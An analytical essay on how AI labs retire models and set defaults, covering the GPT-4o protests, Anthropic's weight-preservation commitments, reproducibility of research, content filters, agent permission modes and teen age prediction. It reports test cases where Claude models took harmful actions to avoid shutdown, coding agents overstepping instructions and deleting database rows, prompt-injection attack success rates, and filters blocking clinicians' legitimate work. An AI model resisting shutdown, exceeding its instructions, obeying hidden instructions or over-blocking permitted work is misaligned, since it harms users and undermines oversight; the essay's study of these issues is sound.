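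Wu's study is by far the largest, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into them. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, not its first removal in August.

In the 27,560 posts that asked for something specific, users most often wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to them or take responsibility (46%), followed by access to GPT-4o (42%). They wanted a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, in about 12% of these posts, and compensation or another remedy in 1%. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% argued that no other model was equivalent. Only about 2% of posts were mainly about what to use instead.

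These percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons but not the coding of demands. In that check, which used a sample of 200 posts, agreement between one human reader and five AI models was moderate to good.

We can't tell from these studies how many users felt this way. People who post under a protest hashtag already agree with the protest, and the accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average. But most people who miss a product never post about it. If OpenAI was counting 500 million people a day, 0.1% would be 500,000 GPT-4o users, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's study. The studies are better evidence of what the complaints were about. Longer notice would have addressed only some of the complaints, since many protesters objected to how little OpenAI explained or didn't want the model retired at all.

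### Was the replacement safer?

OpenAI had a much stronger safety case for retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 than for removing it overnight in August 2025. The GPT-5 that replaced it in August was probably an improvement for people in distress, but a modest one, since its fast version still failed most of OpenAI's difficult mental health tests. The experts who found fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o were reviewing the version that OpenAI had updated in October. By February, free users had GPT-5.2 Instant, which passed nearly all of the mental health tests.

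Many protesters complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. The study ran each script five times with each of three models, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family. An automated tool scored all 2,100 replies.

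| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger but worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

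Whether that makes GPT-5-mini safer overall depends on how much each kind of failure matters. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis detection 30% of the overall score and safe advice 20%. If those weights were swapped, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both score 9.20. Even with the original weights, the difference in overall scores wasn't statistically significant. There is a good case for the original weights, because failing to recognize that a teenager is suicidal is usually worse than saying too much about breathing exercises. But unsafe advice can also be deadly.

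Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments. Its replies varied more than the other models' did, so it sometimes showed unusual insight and sometimes completely overlooked a crisis, which a person in crisis may not notice. They didn't test this explanation on users. The empathy score may also not capture what people missed about GPT-4o. All three models had a median of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a reply that comforts someone from one that only uses the right phrases.

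The study has other weaknesses. The first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and no clinicians have yet checked its scores. GPT-5-mini also wasn't the model that most GPT-4o users moved to. The researchers used GPT-4o through the API, so they may have tested an older version than the one in ChatGPT. Their results are a reason to doubt that newer models are safer in every respect, but they don't show whether OpenAI's actual replacement for GPT-4o was safer.

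### Retirements in 2026

OpenAI has continued to retire models quickly since GPT-4o. It withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. In May, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, and said that retiring models with limited usage would help it serve its newer ones better.

Дорошенко, in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*, reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex on 14 October, on every plan. OpenAI had released it on 23 April, so it was in ChatGPT for 174 days, well under half as long as GPT-4o was the default. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) gives 23 December as GPT-5.6's retirement date.

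| Model | When OpenAI announced its retirement | When it left ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first removal) | No announcement | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o (retirement) | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
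| GPT-5.5 | Mid-September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | About four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Late November 2026 | Due on 23 December 2026 | About a month |

OpenAI has said it will generally retire models two generations back to free computing capacity. The autumn retirements fit that rule, since GPT-5.5 was two generations old when GPT-6 arrived, and GPT-5.6 was when GPT-6.2 did. The rule makes retirements more predictable, but how long a model stays available depends on the pace of releases. A model would be due for retirement about four months after launch if a new generation arrived every two months, and after about two months if one arrived every month. With faster releases, people who want steady behaviour would have to switch models more often, each time to one with a shorter record of public use.

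The next retirement has already drawn complaints. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of the model called the news painful and considered GPT-6.2 inferior. The complaints came only months after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, so people can evidently become attached to a model in less than 451 days. They don't establish that GPT-6.2 is worse, because people who are satisfied with a replacement rarely post about it.

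Retiring GPT-5.6 may also affect people who never chose it. In early December, Pro subscribers who used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance still fell back to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default. If OpenAI retires the whole family, it will have to replace both the fallback and the free default.

API customers usually keep old models for longer, but they can lose more when a lab retires one. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and the first dated version of GPT-4o among the models due to leave the API that day. The list also covered fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples. Those customers have to train a new model and test it again, rather than just change a name in their code.

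### Anthropic's commitments

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and with them Anthropic could run a retired model again. The promise also covers models that the company uses significantly but only internally.

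Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. The company keeps the interview with its own analysis of the model. Anthropic didn't promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic gave several reasons for making retirement less final. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from old ones. Another reason is safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models facing replacement took harmful actions to avoid being shut down, especially if the successor didn't share their values and they had no legitimate way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to resist a less final retirement. Finally, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though Anthropic considers this uncertain.

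The safety argument is plausible but untested. A promise to preserve weights can influence a model only if the model has learned of it, and even then the model's behaviour may not change. The behaviour in the tests might also come from stories about machines resisting shutdown, in which case changing company policy may do little. Still, storing weights is cheap compared with running a model for the public, so the promise could be worth making even if it has only a small chance of helping.

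Anthropic tried the interview process with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers about its retirement were mostly neutral. They included requests to standardize the process and to give more support to users who had become attached to particular models, and Anthropic did some work on both. But a model's answers depend on its training and on how the interviewer phrases the questions, so they are weak evidence of any preferences it may have.

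After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept the model available to paying subscribers and offered API access on request. It also set up a newsletter for the model's essays, after the model had expressed interest in something similar during its interviews. The company didn't promise to do the same for every model.

For someone who relied on GPT-4o, the kind of continued access that Opus 3 has would matter far more than preserved weights. A company that preserves a model's weights could bring the model back, but nobody outside the company can talk to it in the meantime. OpenAI's announcements have focused on usage, improvements in newer models and users' feelings, and OpenAI made no promise about the weights in its GPT-4o announcement. But about 12% of the protesters' posts with demands in Wu's study concerned rights and welfare, a category that includes the moral status of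 AI.

### Experiments nobody can repeat

Retirement also affects scientists, who may have published results about a model that no longer runs. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published between 2018 and June 2026. The researchers used an AI model to extract the name of every model in each paper. They checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and found the extraction about 95% accurate, then compared the names with the companies' retirement schedules.

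Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one that its provider had deprecated, meaning it had announced the model's withdrawal. Many of those models still worked, but 34.3% of the papers used at least one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, about 7%, every closed model had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

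The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because many papers name only a product, such as "ChatGPT". Only 14% of mentions gave an exact version. Scientists are therefore responsible for part of the problem. If a paper doesn't record which version of GPT-4 it used, others couldn't repeat the work even if every version were still running. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist on which authors would state the exact version, whether it is still available, and how others could check the result after its retirement.

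A paper can still be right when its experiment can't be rerun, and researchers can test a general claim on newer models or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Claims about a particular model are harder to check after it is retired. A psychologist studying whether GPT-4o encouraged dependence more than its successors would need the version that ChatGPT users talked to in 2025, which the API no longer offers. OpenAI could probably help by giving vetted researchers access to retired defaults, which would cost much less than keeping them open to the public.

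### How long should the old model stay?

The best reason to retire a model quickly is that it has a known and serious fault. An OpenAI employee posted in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned", and the expert reviews provided some support for this view. Every extra week that such a model stays available, some people get worse answers than they could have had. People who have become dependent on the model may also be the least likely to stop using it voluntarily.

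But the two-generations rule retires models based on age rather than faults. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna did better than GPT-6 Luna at avoiding emotional dependence in users under 18. A company that retired models for safety would at least compare the old model with the new one first, and might find that it should keep the old one.

The argument from cost applies to every model. Dong and colleagues, citing Anthropic, note that the cost of keeping models available grows with the number of models a company serves. Even if few people use an old model, the company has to reserve computers for it that could serve many more people on the default. Charging more for old models would cover some of this cost, but it wouldn't help a company that has too few chips.

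A company that keeps more models available also has to split its safety work among them. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists evaluation and safety monitoring among the burdens of keeping a model available. For instance, when someone discovers a new jailbreak, the company may have to fix it separately in every model. This is a strong argument against keeping ten old models, but a weaker one against keeping the previous default for three months, since the company was already monitoring it.

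However, removing a model suddenly breaks work that people have built around it. Businesses have usually had more protection than individuals. OpenAI, for example, lets Enterprise and Edu workspaces turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt. An independent writer who spent months refining prompts for GPT-4o has a similar problem but no administrator who can turn the model back on. Longer notice helps, and is easy to give if the company already knows when it will need the capacity.

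Grief is harder to deal with, because an overlap may only postpone it. Some people would use the time to say goodbye or get used to another model, while others would become more attached. Naito recommends a short overlap and a gradual rollout, but nobody has tested whether either reduces distress. A fixed end date would probably help, since GPT-4o's users had a long overlap without one after August 2025, and the protest was even larger when that overlap ended.

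Whether to keep an old model available for a while depends on how the harm from its worse answers compares with the harm from removing it suddenly. As a rough illustration, if 500,000 people still use the old model and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for all users in 2025, that is 750 people a week. If the old model answers 10% of them badly and the new one 5%, a 13-week overlap causes about 490 extra bad answers. If one in every 1,000 users would cope with 13 weeks' warning but be seriously harmed by sudden removal, removing the model without warning would harm 500 people, so the two harms would be about equal in number.

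If the old model's users are ten times as likely as others to be in crisis, the overlap causes 4,900 extra bad answers instead. That seems to favour removing the model quickly, but such a vulnerable group would probably also suffer more from losing it. OpenAI could measure the harm from bad answers with the methods it already uses on real conversations. Measuring the harm from losing the model would mean following up with people after a retirement, which none of the studies of the protest did.

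The company can also make the overlap safer. If a message shows signs of a crisis, the company can send it to a better model. It can also stop offering the old model to new users, so the group at risk only shrinks. With these measures, a few months of opt-in access would be reasonable even for a model with GPT-4o's faults. The measures wouldn't be enough for a model that helps people build weapons or damages users' files, because one failure could do too much harm.

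The last reason for an overlap is that the successor might fail. On GPT-5's first day, its router broke, and users could not go back to GPT-4o. A company can guard against this by keeping the old model ready on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the April 2025 update, but it can't reverse the switch until it notices the problem. If the old model is still in the picker, users can switch back as soon as they notice a problem, and a sudden rise in users doing so would be an early warning of a fault in the new default.

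## Default settings around the model

The settings around a model can change while the model stays the same. They control how long it thinks, whether a filter checks its answers, what it may do without asking, and whether it treats the user as a minor. Most people never change these settings, so each default has its own importance for safety, measured in the same way as a default model's.

### Reasoning effort

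Anthropic says it works out a range of reasoning effort levels for each model, trading quality against delay and usage limits, and then picks one as the default in Claude Code. In March 2026 it lowered that default from high to medium but did not change its API. Two programmers using Claude Opus 4.6 that month could therefore get different amounts of reasoning from the same model, depending on whether they used Claude Code or the API.

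Anthropic made the change because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. It reversed the decision in April, and later that month the default was high for every model except Opus 4.7, which had an even higher default. Fortune (2026) reported that, while the change was in effect, Pro subscribers using the desktop version of Claude or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could not adjust the effort level.

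Anthropic's account gives no safety results for medium or high effort. More reasoning might help a model detect that a web page is trying to redirect it, or that a command would delete someone else's file. It might also give an agent more chances to find a way around a restriction. In OpenAI's safety results, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.2 Instant on some measures and worse on others. Because these are two different models, the results only hint at how longer reasoning would affect a single model.

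This uncertainty matters because companies often test models at one effort level and sell them at another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. In a 2026 comparison of coding agents that Anthropic commissioned, GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "max", its highest level, and the Claude models ran at "high". "High" had been the default for most models in Claude Code that spring, so the Claude figures are probably close to what customers got, but many of OpenAI's customers may never have selected the level used for Sol.

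Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of risky requests at maximum reasoning effort, 2% at high and 4% at medium, and the company publishes the 1% figure. If medium is the default and handles 85% of requests, with 10% at high and 5% at maximum, the rate in actual use is 3.65%. If extra reasoning made the model less safe, the published figure would be too high. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing both the default level and how results change with effort, so the simplest remedy is for companies to publish safety scores at the default level too.

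Even a safety test run at a model's default settings can go out of date, because the developer can change those settings later. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, a month after it published the model's safety scores.

A company's standing instructions to a model can cause the same problem. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline in quality. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. It also acknowledged that too few of its staff had been using the public version of Claude Code. It promised to test every change to these instructions more widely and to roll out more slowly any change that might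 reduce intelligence, but it made no equivalent promise for changes that might reduce safety.

### Content filters for developers

Developers who build on a model through an API usually get a second safeguard, a filter that checks users' inputs and the model's answers. Google and Microsoft have chosen opposite defaults for this filter.

In the Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to Google's *Safety settings*. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the filters for OpenAI's models are on by default. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with severity levels from safe to high.

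| If the developer changes nothing | Gemini API | OpenAI models on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and sexual content | Filter off | Blocks medium and high severity |
| Violence and self-harm | "Dangerous content" filter off | Blocks medium and high severity |
| Jailbreak attempts | Filter off | Filter on |
| Instructions hidden in documents | No adjustable filter listed | Filter off |
| Who can turn the main filters off | Already off for everyone | Only customers whom Microsoft has approved |

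Google and Microsoft both have some protections that developers can't remove, or can't remove easily. Google always blocks certain material, such as content that endangers children. On Microsoft's Azure, any customer can make the four main filters stricter or looser but needs approval to turn them off. The approval rule doesn't apply to models on what Microsoft calls serverless endpoints, where customers can disable filtering with a switch.

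Google leaves the filters off because it considers its models safe enough without them. This wasn't always its policy. An earlier version of its documentation listed the default as "Block some" for older models and "Block none" for newer ones.

Whether Google is right depends on how often the model answers harmful requests when there is no filter. Suppose an app receives 100,000 harmful requests and ten million ordinary ones, and the model wrongly answers 1% of the harmful ones. A filter that catches 70% of those mistakes would prevent 700 harmful answers. If it also blocks 0.5% of ordinary requests, that is 50,000 blocked requests, and a developer could reasonably leave the filter off. If the model wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests, the same filter would prevent 3,500 harmful answers without blocking any more ordinary requests. The right setting therefore depends on the model, but Google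 uses the same default for every model since Gemini 2.5.

Azure's filters can hinder legitimate work by blocking ordinary requests. Müller (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to exempt a service that transcribes psychiatric sessions for licensed clinicians, because the filters were blocking material the clinicians had to document. A support request had produced no visible change.

A stricter threshold can also block messages from the people it is meant to protect. Microsoft's examples of low-severity content include a message from a person who describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. The default setting allows that message, but a developer who chose the strictest setting would block it.

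When a developer turns on Google's filter, it blocks text based on how likely the text is to be harmful, regardless of how severe the harm would be, so an unlikely but very serious threat can pass. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a version for customers of Google's cloud platform that also considers severity by default. This version is also off by default for recent models, and developers receive no safety ratings while it is off. A developer who keeps the default therefore doesn't see ratings that might have been a reason to turn the filter on.

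Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, makes developers responsible for "determining the necessary and appropriate safety settings" for their use. Under the 2024 version, developers were to lower the settings only if necessary. A developer who left the settings alone was therefore safe from criticism under the old wording, but has arguably made a choice under the new one, and may not know it. Google may also review apps with "less restrictive" settings under the terms, a provision that is hard to apply when the default is already the least restrictive setting.

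Microsoft also makes customers responsible for ensuring that their apps follow its code of conduct. The practical difference is that an app on Azure still has a filter even if its developer never reads the documentation. Neither contract determines how a court would rule if a user were harmed, because the user never signed it.

Azure leaves its filter for hidden instructions off by default, which deserves more attention than it gets. An agent that reads email or web pages is constantly exposed to these attacks, and people who build such agents quickly are probably the least likely to look for an extra filter. The filter requires developers to format documents in a particular way, which may be why Microsoft doesn't turn it on for everyone.

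### Agent permissions

The maker of a coding agent has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. Anthropic originally set Claude Code to require the user's approval by default for each command and each file change.

Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were for harmless commands, so the high acceptance rates don't prove carelessness. Users refused more often when the decisions were larger and less frequent, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a rival tool, reached a similar view in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, writing that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

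Other users turned off the approval requests. An Anthropic study of agent autonomy from February 2026, as summarised by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. In the study, which the Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic cautions that some of this rise may come from users adjusting a strict default to suit them, as well as from growing trust. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they were not simply less careful.

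By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. About half had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program written in a common language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

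Most Claude Code users had kept the default medium effort level, but many had switched away from the default of asking for permission. A lower effort level is easy to forget, whereas permission requests interrupt users dozens of times a day and include a button to stop them. Users may abandon a default that keeps annoying them within a few weeks, and the setting they choose instead can be much riskier.

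On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action that could do damage and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

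Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than auto mode alone, so manual approval adds almost nothing to auto mode for people who review requests the way these testers did.

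But the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. An engineer about to change a live customer database may read more closely. Anthropic's earlier tests also suggest that 89% could be optimistic for subtler cases. The version of auto mode that Anthropic tested then missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In the same post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. On those figures, a reviewer would have to catch more than about 83% to 89% of dangerous commands to do better than the automated check, which some people surely can, at least for an hour. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

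Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, with more caveats. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had picked the modes themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The figures also don't measure how often sessions get flagged.

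Anthropic also gains from the switch. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and longer unattended runs presumably mean more paid usage. The experiment still deserves weight because its result is too lopsided to be an accident, but an independent group should repeat it with engineers working on their own projects.

The switch to auto mode also left out some of the people who needed it most. Users who had never set a default were moved automatically. Those who had set one, including those who had chosen to skip all checks, were asked at most once whether to switch. Auto mode does, however, suspend users' own broadest approval rules while it is on.

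How much a permission setting matters depends on the model. In the July 2026 comparison with Sol at maximum effort, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks that relied on hidden instructions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no permission checks | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Automated review stopped about 13 in every 100 attacks on Sol from succeeding, but almost none on the Claude models, because those models ignored nearly every attack themselves. The gap between the companies may not appear in other tests, since the company that designed the attacks had tuned them against an older Claude model and Anthropic paid for the work. OpenAI also updated its review system soon after the test. Still, someone setting an organisation's defaults can't judge the permission setting without knowing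 which model it will apply to.

Google handles the same problem by contract. Its API terms make developers "solely responsible" for what its agent services do and forbid them from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. If people approve 97% of such requests anyway, that rule protects Google more than the user.

### Accounts for teenagers

Effort, filters and permissions have the same default for everyone using a product, but protections for minors depend on a guess about the user's age. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether each account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the hours when it is active and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

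Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a separate version of ChatGPT if its system judges them to be under 18 or they give an age between 13 and 17, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. When the system is unsure of a user's age, it treats the user as a minor. OpenAI's pages on age prediction describe changes to content and features but don't mention a different model, so the company's choice between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna may still affect teenagers with free accounts. The two models scored very differently on emotional dependence in under-18s.

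If the system takes a 15-year-old for an adult, the child loses the extra protections, and nobody may notice. *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The error would do more harm if OpenAI went ahead with its plan to let adults generate erotic content. Parents can't correct it on their own, because OpenAI accepts proof of age only from the account holder, and a teenager who enjoys the adult version has little reason to provide it.

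The opposite error is treating an adult as a teenager, which blocks their access to lawful material until they prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version who saw verification as an invasion of privacy. They may need to send a live selfie or a government ID to the company Persona, which deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass the ID to OpenAI. Before the launch, OpenAI called ID checks a "privacy compromise for adults" but considered them worthwhile. Most people lose only a few minutes to verification, but the burden could be much greater for someone without documents, or someone who talks to ChatGPT about things they would not want linked to their name.

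Reducing one error usually increases the other. The table uses a hypothetical 100 million accounts, ten million of which belong to minors. The 12% matches the reported figure, and the other rates are invented.

| How the system is set | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of teenage accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 12% of minors, misjudges 5% of adults | 1.2 million | 4.5 million | 34% |
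| Misses 6% of minors, misjudges 12% of adults | 0.6 million | 10.8 million | 53% |

The stricter setting protects 600,000 more minors and restricts 6.3 million more adults, or 10.5 adults for each minor. That seems fair if the adult can fix the mistake with a selfie and the child might otherwise be drawn into sexual role-play, but it is harder to defend if verification doesn't work. In November 2026, OpenAI warned on its help page that the mobile app was showing a "Verify age" button to some people who couldn't use it.

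The calculation also assumes that the teenage version protects its users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But testers' conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating triggered no alerts on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent. Some protections got worse after the launch. If protections fail this often, estimating age more accurately won't help much, and parents who trust the label may watch less closely.

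### Laws and guidance on defaults

Several laws already regulate default settings, mostly to protect personal data. Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. This covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. The requirement applies to settings such as whether a chatbot remembers past conversations, but it applies to the choice of model only where models differ in how they handle data. For example, a European company that made Claude Fable its employees' default might have to justify Anthropic normally keeping their conversations for 30 days. Article 25 doesn't address whether one model flatters people more than another.

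The UK's children's code, which the Information Commissioner's Office has expected online services to follow since September 2021, goes further. Services that children are likely to use must set privacy to high by default unless there is a compelling reason not to, and must keep location tracking and most profiling off. They must also either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk or give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option would avoid guessing ages but would treat every adult as a possible child. Age prediction is in some tension with the rule on profiling because it analyses people's behaviour, though the code allows profiling that protects children. Like the GDPR, the code covers data, so a company could comply with it in full and still give teenagers its less safe model.

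In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries urged software makers to ship products that are "secure by default", meaning safe to use as they come, without extra charges or expert configuration. Guidelines on AI systems that CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published later that year apply much the same principle to the options that users can configure. That means a filter against hidden instructions should be on unless developers turn it off. The same idea could also extend to the choice of model. A company that followed it would hesitate to give an agent a default model if one in five attacks on that model succeeded. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't cover how to pick a model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of the idea into law by requiring software sold in the EU to have a secure default configuration. Most of the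 act's duties are due to start in December 2027.

Laws about chatbots themselves are newer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* lists the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243 among the rules that any age check for chatbot users has to meet. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. The company must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. For all users, it must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

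The duties towards minors depend on what the company "knows", and it isn't obvious whether a prediction that a user is probably 15 counts as knowledge. If it does, a company that never tries to estimate age could have fewer duties than one that does. The law affects the choice of model only indirectly. A reminder every three hours works equally well with any model, but a company would find it harder to argue that its procedure was adequate if its default model often mishandled conversations about suicide.
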